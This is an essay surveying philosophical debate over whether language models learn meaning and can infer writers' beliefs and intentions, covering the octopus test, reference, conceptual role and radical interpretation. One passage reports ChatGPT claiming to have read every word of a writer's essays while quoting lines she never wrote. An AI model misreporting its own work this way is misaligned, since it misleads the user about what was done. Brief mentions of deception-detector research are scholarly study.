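| | Assistant brings a slab for "slab" and a block for "block" | Assistant does the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Builder calls "slab" for a slab and "block" for a block** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
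| **Builder does the reverse** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two of the four combinations work, and once the men have reached either, neither can do better by changing on his own. Nothing about the sounds makes one better than the other. Lewis thought precedent often decides such cases, because each man does what worked last time, expecting the other to do the same and to expect it of him. A convention is a regularity that people follow because others follow it, and they would have followed a different one if the others had. On this account, the connection between "slab" and slabs consists of people's expectations about each other, which last because everyone wants the right stone.

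If the builder needed the two kinds of stone equally often and in no particular order, a list of his calls would look the same under either convention, so it would not show which one the men had adopted. Real texts contain far more than a list of calls, so the example does not show that conventions can't be inferred from them. Lewis's account also gives some support to those who reject the cooperative view, because a convention belongs to a whole population and a newcomer can rely on it without having helped to set it up.

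Herbert Clark (1996), in *Using Language*, argued that using language is a joint action, like waltzing or playing a duet, that neither person can complete alone. Waltzing is more than two people's separate steps because each dancer responds to the other. In conversation, the speaker presents words, means something by them, and proposes something for the two people to do together, while the listener identifies the words, recognises what the speaker means, and considers the proposal.

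Bender and Koller repeat two of Clark's examples of expressions that people make up for the occasion. A photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", which means posing with a hand inside the coat. Someone else advises against inviting "two China trips" to the same party, meaning two people who have recently been to China. No dictionary gives these meanings. But a reader who had never met the speaker could probably work out the second one, since party guests are people. Understanding a new expression does not always require a history with the person who made it up.

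In *Origins of Human Communication*, Michael Tomasello (2008) imagines two friends walking to a library when one of them points at some bicycles by the wall. With no background, the gesture would be baffling. But suppose one of the friends has just been through a bad break-up and one of the bicycles belongs to her former boyfriend. If both friends know this, and know that they both know it, the gesture can mean that he is inside and they might want to go somewhere else.

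Tomasello calls the ability that makes this possible *shared intentionality*. It is the human ability to form goals together and to attend to something together, each aware that the other is doing so. He thinks that infants have this ability before they can speak, and that language grew out of gestures that relied on it. Part of his evidence comes from chimpanzees, which tend to look at a container when a person points to it to show where food is, but then choose among the containers at random. When the person instead strains to reach a container, as if to take the food, they choose that one. Tomasello concludes that chimpanzees understand what someone wants but don't expect anyone to be trying to help them by telling them something. If he is right, an animal can infer what another wants without recognizing that the other is trying to communicate, and a program might do the same. However,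 a program's training text contains a great many examples of people helpfully informing each other.

### What children need in order to learn words

Bender and Koller dispute a common argument in favour of language models, that children learn to talk just by listening. They cite an experiment by Patricia Kuhl in which infants from English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but infants who heard Mandarin from television or radio did not. Catherine Snow and colleagues had also noted in passing that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German.

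They also cite studies of *joint attention*, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know it. Dare Baldwin found that toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned new labels from an adult who was attending to an object with them, but not from a voice behind a screen. Tomasello and Michael Farrar observed toddlers at 15 and 21 months, and found that those whose caregivers more often named what the child was already looking at had larger vocabularies. Rechele Brooks and Andrew Meltzoff found that babies of 10 or 11 months who more often followed an adult's gaze while making sounds themselves understood more words seven or eight months later.

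Kuhl's experiment concerns sounds, not meanings. The recordings presumably contained the contrasts between the sounds, so the infants' failure suggests that they need a live partner to use that information. Another learner might not need one. Baldwin's experiment bears more directly on meaning. A toddler who hears a new word from a speaker behind a screen has little reason to connect it with any particular object. Joint attention provides evidence about what the speaker is naming, but other evidence might also work. Adults often learn a word from a book by working out its meaning from the sentence, although they already know what most of the other words refer to. The findings about vocabulary and gaze are correlations, and some parents may name things more often because their children already respond to names.

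Bender and Koller conclude that, since children do not learn meaning from text or sound alone, we should not expect machines to do so. The studies support that as a first guess, but they don't show that machines can't learn meaning this way, because a language model is trained on far more words than any child hears and does not have an infant's limits on attention and memory.

### The octopus test

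Bender and Koller's main argument does not depend on children. They define meaning as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

The relation M contains every pair (e, i) in which e is an expression in a language and i is a communicative intention that people can use e to convey. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. A second relation, C, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, s. A speaker with the intention i chooses an expression whose conventional meaning suits the situation. The listener recovers s, then uses knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind to infer i.

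Communicative intentions are about things outside language, such as a bank account or a window the speaker wants someone to open. Bender and Koller call the observable side of language *form*, which includes marks on a page and the bytes of a computer file. They claim that a system trained only on form gets too little information to learn either relation.

They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands. Each finds a telegraph, and they exchange messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot visit the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable, and answers A in B's place.

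Bender and Koller think that O could manage small talk. A and B chat mainly to keep each other company, so O only has to send coherent messages like B's. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it, and asks how it might be improved. O does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it may notice that B used to praise A's similarly worded messages about mangoes and nails, and reply "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied with this, but Bender and Koller say that only A gives the reply meaning, by assuming that it came from someone with something to convey and then working out what it was.

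Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks B to help her think of a weapon. O can't connect the words with sticks or bears, so it can't offer useful help, and A would discover the deception if she survived long enough. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" They then rewrote the plea as a story in which a survivalist gives advice. One continuation included advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store.

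They expected readers to object that a large enough body of text would solve the problem. They answer that the amount of text is irrelevant, because O can listen for as long as it likes. They make the same point about a program that must run Java code after reading only code, and about one that must answer questions about photographs after seeing text and photographs only separately. They add that O could not memorise all the replies it would need, because people constantly have new things to say about a changing world, and O would need infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But this argument applies only to an octopus that memorises, not to one that infers the hidden causes of the messages.

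### Replies to the octopus

Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, objects to the step from "meaning is not in the text" to "meaning cannot be learned from the text". The same reasoning would rule out learning any latent variable, yet statisticians routinely learn latent variables from data. In a hidden Markov model, for example, a system moves between unobserved states, each of which tends to produce certain observations. A learner can sometimes recover the states from the observations alone, and would then need only a little more information to match the states it had found to the real ones. Michael acknowledges that this example depends on a very strong assumption, that the learner knows in advance what kind of process it is dealing with.

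He extends the story to words. Suppose O has learned from the messages where every colour word falls on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of those terms refer to. O then comes ashore, and A shows it examples of each. O should now be able to apply the word "lavender" correctly, though nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael thinks O learned the word partly underwater and partly on land. In an online discussion of the paper, Bender agreed that a "toe hold" combined with the patterns in language could in principle take a learner a long way. The remaining disagreement is about how much of a toehold O needs and whether it could get one from the messages alone.

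Michael also thinks that many critics misread the test. Bender and Koller inferred that O would fail with the bear from their view that it lacks meaning, not the reverse, and the bear only illustrates what B has that O does not. Their prediction is also very hard to refute. They claim that O would fail some sufficiently sensitive test, so a sceptic can always say that the right test has not come up yet. Similarly, they say that if a program learned to translate accurately from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translations to learn from, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, or it might show that accurate translation does not require understanding. If that second reading is always available, no success in producing text could prove them wrong.

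Some of Bender and Koller's more specific predictions were easier to check. They expected arithmetic to be beyond any system trained only to predict text, and GPT-2 failed to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly in five attempts. According to Michael, the blogger Gwern Branwen soon found that GPT-3 got such questions right. With some coaxing, it also gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Michael was not impressed by the advice, because the training text almost certainly contained guidance on dealing with wild animals, which the model could have approximately recalled. But he thinks GPT-2's failures are weak evidence too, because GPT-2 had learned only to continue web pages, not to give helpful answers.

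Current assistants answer the bear request sensibly without special prompting. But the request is no longer a fair test of a text-only predictor, because these assistants have had post-training and their training text very probably includes the octopus paper and years of argument about it. New emergencies that nobody has written about would be a better test, and the stranger the requests, the harder it is to explain good answers as recall. Michael warns sceptics against keeping a "grand excuse" that would let them dismiss any result.

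A language model also learns from more varied text than the octopus does. O has only the messages between two people on two islands, whereas a language model is trained on the writings of hunters, carpenters and park rangers. The story is persuasive largely because O has so little text, though Bender and Koller intend their argument to hold for any amount. An octopus that had read a whole library might give A excellent advice about sticks but still be unable to pick out a coconut from a pile of fruit.

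### The enactive version

In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) go further than Bender and Koller. They write from the enactive approach to cognitive science, which starts from living bodies acting in the world. They argue that grand claims about language models depend on two assumptions. The first, *language completeness*, is that a language is a complete and stable thing that a program could model. The second, *data completeness*, is that a dataset can capture everything essential about a language. They reject both because they see language as something people do, which includes gestures, tone, pauses and what people leave unsaid.

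They name three features of human language that they believe language models lack and probably cannot have in their current form. The first is *embodiment*, since speakers are living bodies with needs and skills. The second is *participation*. Two people at a job interview are already coordinating their behaviour before either speaks, and whatever one says responds to the other or anticipates a response. The third is *precariousness*. A living body breaks down unless it keeps acting to maintain itself, and an encounter between people can also break down. Each remark relieves one tension and creates others, which keeps the conversation going. On this view, the simplest real use of language is more like playing with a baby who can't talk yet than like producing grammatical sentences without a body.

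The inferential view needs neither assumption. Bayes' rule works on incomplete evidence, and a program could learn a good deal about writers from partial records of a changing language. Birhane and McGann have a better case about what it takes to be a *linguistic agent*, someone who does things with words and has something at stake in doing them. But a historian can work out from a dead politician's letters what he feared, even though the two have no relationship that could go wrong. Birhane and McGann might answer that the historian learned to read people by living among them. That would make precariousness a condition for acquiring the skill, but it wouldn't show that every use of the skill requires something to be at stake.

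They also say that a language model's output is not the same phenomenon as human language, just as an Airbus is not a guide to how hummingbirds fly. The comparison also counts against them, because an Airbus does fly, even though it does so differently from a hummingbird.

### Three different objections

The octopus has three disadvantages, which discussions of language models often treat as one. It cannot see the islands, so it misses the context of the messages. It has never handled a coconut or met a bear, so it lacks experience of what the words are about. And until it cuts the cable, it only overhears a conversation between other people.

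A person can have any one of these disadvantages without the others. A mechanic advising a stranded motorist by phone knows cars and can ask questions, but cannot see this car. Someone blind from birth who discusses a sunset with friends on a beach shares their situation and takes part in the conversation, but has never seen a colour. A silent passenger in the stopped driver's car can see the officer and knows what it is like to want to get out of trouble, but takes no part in the conversation.

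How much context a system lacks varies. Writers describe a lot of context in their text, and developers can supply more by giving the system earlier messages or a camera. The system and the user must also share that context. In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that a reliable system would need an explicit, stable model of its common ground with the user, which he says language models do not have.

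More context would not supply missing experience. Whether descriptions could stand in for it depends partly on how words for experiences get their meaning, and Wittgenstein only partly supports the cooperative view on this question. He imagines that everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle", and that nobody can look into anyone else's box. The boxes might contain different things, or nothing, and the word could still have a use. If "pain" worked the same way, a private sensation would not give the word its meaning. But Wittgenstein connects the word with how living people behave when something hurts, and a predictor trained only on text has only descriptions of that behavior.

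If the silent passenger misunderstands the driver, she cannot ask him what he meant, and he has no reason to correct her. A camera or more experience of life would not solve this problem. A text-only predictor is in the same position throughout its training, since nobody wrote the text for it and nobody answers it. Once it is used as a chatbot, people address it and it can ask them what they mean. The objection that it does not take part in conversation therefore applies more fully to its training than to its later use.

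## The case that words have meaning without the user's intentions or experience

A system's sentences might be meaningful even if it never takes part in a conversation. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think it is a mistake to look for the meaning of a text in somebody's mind or experience. That is where meaning is found according to both the inferential and cooperative views, whether the mind or experience is the writer's or that of people doing something together.

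Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss an example from the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. Someone asks the chatbot Claude for the capital of Spain, and it outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Stone and Stojnić ask whether this output is a true English sentence about Madrid, and set aside whether Claude itself means anything by it.

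Stone and Stojnić point out that we can call a chatbot's replies false only if they mean something. In 2025, for example, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked if it was really reading them, it said it was reading every word, and it quoted lines she had never written.

### Reference through a word's history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a model's words can be about things in the world. They draw on *externalism*, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as where the word came from.

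In their main example, ants crawling through sand happen to leave a track that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts a friend the same words. All he knows about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano comes from an article consisting of that one sentence, which is false because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. If Luke's beliefs determined whom he was writing about, his message would be a true statement about Gödel. But most people would say that he has written something false about Peano, and that the ants have written nothing about anyone.

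According to Saul Kripke, people attach a name to someone, as at a baptism, and others then learn it from them in a long chain. Luke's use of "Peano" is at the end of a chain that starts with Peano. Hilary Putnam made a similar point about people who can't tell elms from beeches. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" must refer to beeches even when that person uses it. Putnam thought ordinary speakers defer to people who can tell the trees apart.

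Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different compound, which he called XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word still referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models. The name "Peano" reached the training text through a chain of writers that leads back to Peano. A model trained on Luke's article might join that chain as Luke did, even though neither can inspect it. This reply is compatible with Bender and Koller's main argument, which is about whether a system can *learn* the relation between words and meanings from form. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the words it produces refer.

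Mandelkern and Linzen end with the example of Izzy, who has been in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. If he learned to send sensible messages, including one about Peano, most people would presumably accept that he was referring to Peano. Izzy is a persuasive example partly because he is a person, and we assume he means it when he writes "Get me out of here!" Their central question is whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the same way, and they don't claim to have settled it. As evidence that it does, they point out that current models use language in ways that look ordinary.

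### Objections to the historical account

According to Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, Kripke's chains require intentions as well as causes. Kripke thought that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is causally connected to the emperor but isn't talking about him. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that reference may require a slight, unspoken intention to follow the community, one that a young child could have, but they leave open whether models have even that.

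Ostertag also argues that a word's history can't determine what it refers to. The history of "water" on Earth involves H₂O and not XYZ, which explains why our word doesn't refer to XYZ. But everyone who has encountered water has also encountered oxygen, so history doesn't explain why the word doesn't refer to oxygen. Deferring to chemists does not solve the problem, because what chemists count as water varies with the experiment.

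This objection may be less damaging for models than it looks. The people who established the word "water" had to settle somehow that it was not a word for oxygen, but a newcomer who borrows the word doesn't have to. It is harder to say what counts as borrowing a word, and Kripke's answer depends on the borrower's intention.

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, argue that externalism covers only a narrow class of expressions. They accept that it may work for names and for natural kinds such as water. But nobody could have pointed at democracy and named it, and the history of that word leads back to people's concepts. "Here" normally refers to the speaker's location, and a model does not seem to have a location in the relevant sense. To know who "us" refers to, we often have to guess whom the speaker has in mind.

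Their deeper objection is that words don't refer at all, and that people use words to refer. On this view, Luke's message and the ants' track give a reader the same marks, and the difference is that the reader suspects Luke meant something. This view is hard to reconcile with their wish to hold models accountable. They worry that if "Peano" in a model's biography of Peano refers to nobody, the biography's mistaken claims are false only under a reader's interpretation. They suggest that the characters a model plays, rather than the model itself, might count as members of a linguistic community.

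### Meaning as conceptual role

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) starts from terms with no obvious referent. "Justice" is meaningful although nobody can point to it. People can also understand "aphid-sized accordion", and reason about where a king of San Francisco would live, although neither exists.

Even a word for an ordinary object may not get its meaning from the objects it refers to. A postage stamp is usually a small piece of paper, but a country could issue stamps made of glass, or stamps bigger than a house for very large parcels. Nobody who knows the word has considered all the things it might apply to. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that something is a stamp, roughly, because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The concept depends on the concepts of payment, letters and delivery. When credit cards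 came into use, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them, because their concept of payment had changed.

This is *conceptual-role semantics*, the view that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. The equation f = ma is another example. It relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them separately, and most people who use it could say little about what the three quantities ultimately are.

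Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, like colour. Bender and Koller's octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", such as what one looks like, but it may have much of the rest. Piantadosi and Hill compare the octopus to people who lived before anyone knew that water was H₂O. Those people had a poorer concept of water than we do, but the word still had meaning for them, so on this view having meaning is a matter of degree.

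They think a model can learn conceptual roles from text because those roles helped to produce the text, much as we can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which gravity produces. They also cite a result from physics that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with several dimensions from a record of a single measurement over time. This result serves only as an analogy, since they do not show that writing meets the conditions for such a reconstruction. Their reasoning resembles the inferential view's, except that the hidden cause is a set of concepts that many people share, not one writer's state of mind. They say that whether a given model has learned these roles depends on how its internal states relate to each other, which we can't tell from its architecture and training data.

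The two accounts conflict in the Twin Earth thought experiment. "Water" could have played the same role in the thinking of people on both planets while referring to different liquids, so role alone can't determine reference. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this because they don't think meaning requires reference.

Others doubt that a word's role is enough to give it meaning, even when the word refers to nothing. The usual example is "and". Someone who accepts two statements may join them with "and", and someone who accepts the joined statement may infer either part. A system that follows these rules may therefore mean *and*. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that an electronic AND-gate has the same pattern, since its output is on only when both its inputs are on. The pattern could describe lights or voltages as well as statements.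 They conclude that "and" expresses conjunction only if the items it joins already have meaning. A large network of concepts is harder to reinterpret than one gate, although Max Newman's objection to purely structural accounts suggests that more structure may not be enough.

### Whether meaning requires intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main argument is short:

1. For an expression to have a literal meaning on some occasion, whoever produces it must have suitable intentions and beliefs about meaning.
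2. Large language models do not have them.
3. So the outputs of large language models have no literal meaning.

They support the first premise with the example of Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally assumes she means that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what Sita said is false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because that is what she intended, even though the other interpretation was more natural and would have made her statement true.

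They then extend the point to words that are not ambiguous. The same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to connect a particular use of them to English. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, and they think the speaker's intention determines which variety she is speaking. That intention can be unconscious. It is enough that her thought about a car boot explains why she says "boot".

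They support the second premise by describing how models work. A model receives numbers that stand for tokens, and it would process them in the same way if they stood for parts of a protein. It learns to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next one. They also say that a model represents "bat" by the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about, so nothing inside the model could determine which kind it means.

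The claim about vectors is true only of the first step of processing. A model then adjusts each token's vector according to the surrounding text. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a study by Andy Coenen and colleagues, who found that in a model called BERT, the adjusted vectors for an ambiguous word form separate clusters for its different senses. This shows that something inside a model can distinguish the senses, though not that BERT intends any of them.

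The same finding weakens one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objections to Cappelen and Dever's 2021 proposal that a system's word can refer to the main causal source of the information the system associates with it, whatever the system intends. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that millions of people are called Muhammad, so if most of what a model has learned under that name comes from a famous boxer, the model would be talking about the boxer even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score. That follows only if the model combines its information about all the Muhammads.

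Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have to explain why chatbots are so useful if their outputs mean nothing. They answer that readers pretend a competent English speaker wrote the output, and so give it an "ersatz" meaning. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot's answer mentions a bat, it is useful to take "bat" to mean the animal, because the reader then learns something true. They accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, but only because the copier preserves what Carson meant.

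Stone and Stojnić describe the dispute as a disagreement over which of three inconsistent claims to reject: chatbots' output is meaningful, output is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the output is meaningful. In a 2025 book manuscript, Cappelen and Dever hold that ChatGPT has intentions, beliefs and desires, and that it is a linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with humans, which they call the "Whole Hog Thesis". Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what a communicative intention would be in such a system.

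Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires intentions, even in people. Suppose a trivia contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae" by a slip of the tongue. The contestant didn't intend to say "rats", but the answer still has a meaning, and it would lose points because it is false. On their account, which word someone produces depends on which item their language-producing machinery selected and on that item's history, back to the coining of the word. The word then carries its conventional meaning automatically. They argue that a model also selects words it has acquired from text with the right kind of history. The model doesn't need to take part in the conventions of English, just as a chess program's moves count as chess moves although the program isn't trying to follow the rules.

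This account can also explain Sita's mistake. She selected the word for the animal, so her sentence was about an animal. But she also intended that meaning, so her case can't show whether intention or selection determines what a sentence means. The two differ in the trivia contest, where Stone and Stojnić's account gives the more natural answer.

Pronouns are harder to explain without the speaker's intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." "She" could be either woman, and they think only the speaker's intention can settle which. Stone and Stojnić reply that rules of language determine what pronouns refer to, and that speakers can't override these rules at will. In an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler, people hear that Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and that George W. Bush absolutely worships "her".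 It would make sense for Bush to worship Thatcher, but listeners report that the speaker seems to have used the wrong pronoun for Reagan, apparently because the parallel between the two clauses forces that reading.

The example is good evidence that intention does not always decide what a pronoun refers to. But Stone and Stojnić accept that some sentences have two possible structures, each with its own rule for the pronoun. "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" can mean that Liz was retaliating against Phil, or that she joined in against Stanley. Something still has to determine which structure a particular output has, and Stone and Stojnić offer much less evidence about what determines a model's sentence structure than about its choice of words.

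### Søgaard's map of the debate

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts earlier work into five positions. He distinguishes *inferential semantics* from *referential semantics*. The first concerns relations between pieces of text, such as "buying a car" implying "buying a vehicle", while the second connects words to the world.

| Position | Supporters, according to Søgaard |
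|---|---|
| Models have syntax and no semantics | Bender and Koller |
| Models have inferential semantics only | Piantadosi and Hill; Baggio and Murphy |
| Models also have referential semantics, because their internal structure resembles that of other representations of the world | Søgaard, in earlier work |
| Models also have referential semantics, because of their place in chains of communication | Mandelkern and Linzen; Cappelen and Dever |
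| Models have inferential semantics, and only chatbots trained on human feedback can gain referential semantics | Coelho Mollo and Millière |

Søgaard combines internal structure with chains of communication. He thinks structure is the more natural explanation for colour words, and chains for names. He also suspects that people who say models have no semantics really accept that models have inferential semantics, since models draw correct inferences about text they could not have memorised. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are an exception, because they deny that a model means anything by "and" even if it follows all the rules for using it.

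Søgaard objects that the last position in the table allows two identical models to differ in whether their words refer. Suppose a model is already so good that training on feedback changes nothing in it. On this position, its words would refer after the training but not before. Søgaard finds this absurd, but an externalist might not, since people on Earth and Twin Earth can have the same beliefs and still refer to different liquids. Coelho Mollo and Millière may not hold this position anyway. They write that what matters is the function learning selected a system's internal states to perform, and that in some domains predicting text may be enough to select states that track the structure behind the data.

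### What a sentence means and what its writer intended

None of these accounts of meaning shows that a model knows what a writer was thinking. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If that community's texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same internal numbers as a model trained on English. An externalist can say that the two models' words refer to different things because the models have different histories. But on that view, a model's "Madrid" refers to Madrid because of something outside the model, so the reference is not evidence that the model has inferred anything about anyone.

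Conceptual roles are more relevant to inference about people. A model that has learned how jealousy relates to suspicion and lying has some of the knowledge it needs to interpret a jealous person's letter. To work out whether a particular writer is jealous, it also needs evidence about that person.

Stone and Stojnić describe a doctor who accidentally sends a nurse a message meant for his child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." The nurse tests a patient at four and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. A model could interpret the message as the nurse did, and be right about what its words meant, without knowing that the doctor was thinking about school.

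## Whether text can single out one set of beliefs and intentions

The doctor's message about a test at four o'clock could have expressed two quite different thoughts, but a few more words would probably have shown which one he had. If he had also mentioned spelling, for example, he would probably not have been writing to a nurse. In harder cases the state of mind is not identifiable, because people in two different states write the same things equally often, and more text of the same kind does not help.

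Suppose that everyone who comments on a certain claim, p, is either honest or a deceiver. The honest speakers, who make up 95% of the total, believe p, while the deceivers believe that p is false. Both say "p" with probability 0.9 whenever somebody asks, and otherwise stay silent. A reader who sees one of them say "p" can apply Bayes' rule:

P(honest | "p") = (0.95 × 0.9) / (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.855 / 0.9 = 0.95

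The statements don't change the probability that the speaker is honest, which stays at the prior of 95%. Another hundred statements from the same person wouldn't change it either, as long as the deceivers keep matching the honest speakers. The reader can still forecast "p" with a probability of 0.9 every time, and no forecaster could do better, so knowing who is honest would not improve a program's training score. Nor can the 95% be worked out from these statements, because they would look the same if half the speakers were deceivers.

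Now suppose the reader finds a diary entry that an honest speaker is five times as likely to write as a deceiver. The entry raises the odds of honesty from 19:1 to 95:1, a probability of about 99%. It is informative because deceivers write differently in private. A spy who expected somebody to read his diary might fake that too, and then the odds would stay at 19:1. So the amount of text matters less than whether it includes situations in which people with different beliefs write different things.

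### Forecasts that agree and explanations that don't

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that the forecasts of two such readers will almost certainly come closer and closer together if both watch the same endless series of events and update by Bayes' rule. The readers can start with different probabilities, as long as neither rules out anything that the other considers possible. Statisticians call this convergence the *merging of opinions*.

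People whose forecasts converge may still explain what they see differently. Two people who watch a coin land heads 60% of the time will both come to forecast 60%, whatever they expected at first. One may still believe that the coin is weighted and the other that the person tossing it has a trick, if both would have the same effect. In the same way, a reader who thinks that 95% of the speakers are honest and a reader who thinks that half of them are will both forecast "p" with a probability of 0.9. Their forecasts agree before they read any statements, and no statement will bring them closer to agreeing on how many speakers are honest.

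Yudkowsky describes text as a shadow, and a CT scanner reconstructs the inside of a body from X-ray shadows taken at many angles. This is an inverse problem, which means inferring causes from their effects. Such a problem is under-determined if several causes fit the same effects, as many pairs of numbers fit x + y = 10. A scan can reveal a tumour but not the mutation that started it, because tumours with different mutations can look the same on a scan. One person's letters, complaints and shopping lists are something like shadows from different angles. They might show that she distrusts doctors without showing which of two childhood illnesses caused her distrust.

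People solve under-determined problems by adding assumptions, for instance that neighbouring points in a body usually have similar density. Inferring beliefs and intentions from text requires assumptions about how people think and talk, and philosophers debated these long before language models existed.

### Interpreting a stranger

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagines a linguist trying to translate a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past, a local speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word might mean an attached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since all three are always present together. The linguist could point first to the ears and then to the tail and ask whether this is the same gavagai, but he would already need to have translated the local word for "same", which might mean "belongs to the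 same animal as". Quine concluded that two translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still be incompatible. He called this the *indeterminacy of translation*, and he thought there was no further fact about which manual was right.

Donald Davidson pointed out that the same utterance can fit different combinations of belief and meaning. In his example from "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), a ketch sails by and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The friend may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, a similar two-masted boat, or he may have seen it clearly and use the word "yawl" differently. We can work out what he means only if we assume something about what he believes. Davidson's *principle of charity* is to assume that speakers are mostly right and mostly consistent, by our own standards. He considered this necessary because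 he thought we could not recognise a creature as having beliefs at all if we took most of them to be false. The risk is that a charitable interpreter will attribute his own opinions to people who don't hold them.

The friend might also be lying, so desires are a third unknown. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) separates honesty from truthfulness with the example of a paranoid referee who makes a false call but is honest, because he believes there has been a bribe. Someone who has only the false statement cannot tell him from a corrupt referee.

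In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis imagined that we knew every physical fact about a man called Karl and had to work out from them his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words, all at once. Lewis proposed several constraints on a solution. Karl should believe and want roughly what we would have if we had lived his life, his actions should make sense given his beliefs and desires, and he should generally try to be truthful in his own language. Lewis trusted that these constraints would leave little undetermined. If someone proved that two very different solutions satisfied every known constraint, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

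David Chalmers points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that Davidson restricted his interpreter to facts about behaviour, while Lewis's interpreter may also use facts about what is inside the speaker's head. A text-only predictor has less evidence than either. It receives the word "yawl" but can't observe the boat, and Cheng and Cotterell derive limits on what anyone can recover without such context.

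Some philosophers think that, past a certain point, there is no further fact about what a person believes. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes to Davidson and Daniel Dennett the view that having a belief just is behaving in ways that make sense as the actions of someone with that belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of a man who arrives at work without his keycard and says he left it at home. Many slightly different beliefs, such as that he left it on the bed, would predict everything he does, and there may be no fact about which of them he has.

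This is reasonable for the keycard, but it doesn't resolve the case of the deceiver. Philosophers who hold this view, called interpretivists, consider all of a person's behaviour, including what the person would do in other circumstances. A deceiver who says "p" would bet against p if the stakes were high enough. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a definition by Ward and colleagues under which an agent believes a claim if it acts as though the claim is true and would act differently on observing that it is false. An experimenter can test for this by changing what the agent observes, but a reader of old letters can't. Behaviour may therefore determine belief, as interpretivists hold, while text still doesn't determine behaviour.

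### Desires and irrationality

A general preference for simple explanations is a less specific assumption than charity, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that it is not enough to infer what people want.

They divide a person into two parts. The reward function, R, gives a score to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The planner, p, turns those wants into a policy, π, which is a complete rule for what the person does in every situation:

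p(R) = π

The observer in their set-up already knows the policy π and the environment perfectly, so further observation would add nothing. If writing counts as a kind of action, a perfect predictor of someone's text is in the same position with regard to that person's writing. Even so, the policy does not determine the reward function R, because for any R there is a planner that ignores it and produces π.

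A planner like that looks like a cheat, and Occam's razor is the usual remedy for cheats. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. They find three absurd accounts of a person that are about as simple as any account can be:

1. The person wants nothing and just follows π.
2. The person wants only to do whatever π prescribes, and always succeeds.
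3. The person wants only to avoid doing what π prescribes, and always fails.

The proof starts with any account that fits the person's behaviour. Running that account's planner on its reward function yields π in one short step, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the three absurd accounts. So none of the three can be much longer than the shortest account that fits.

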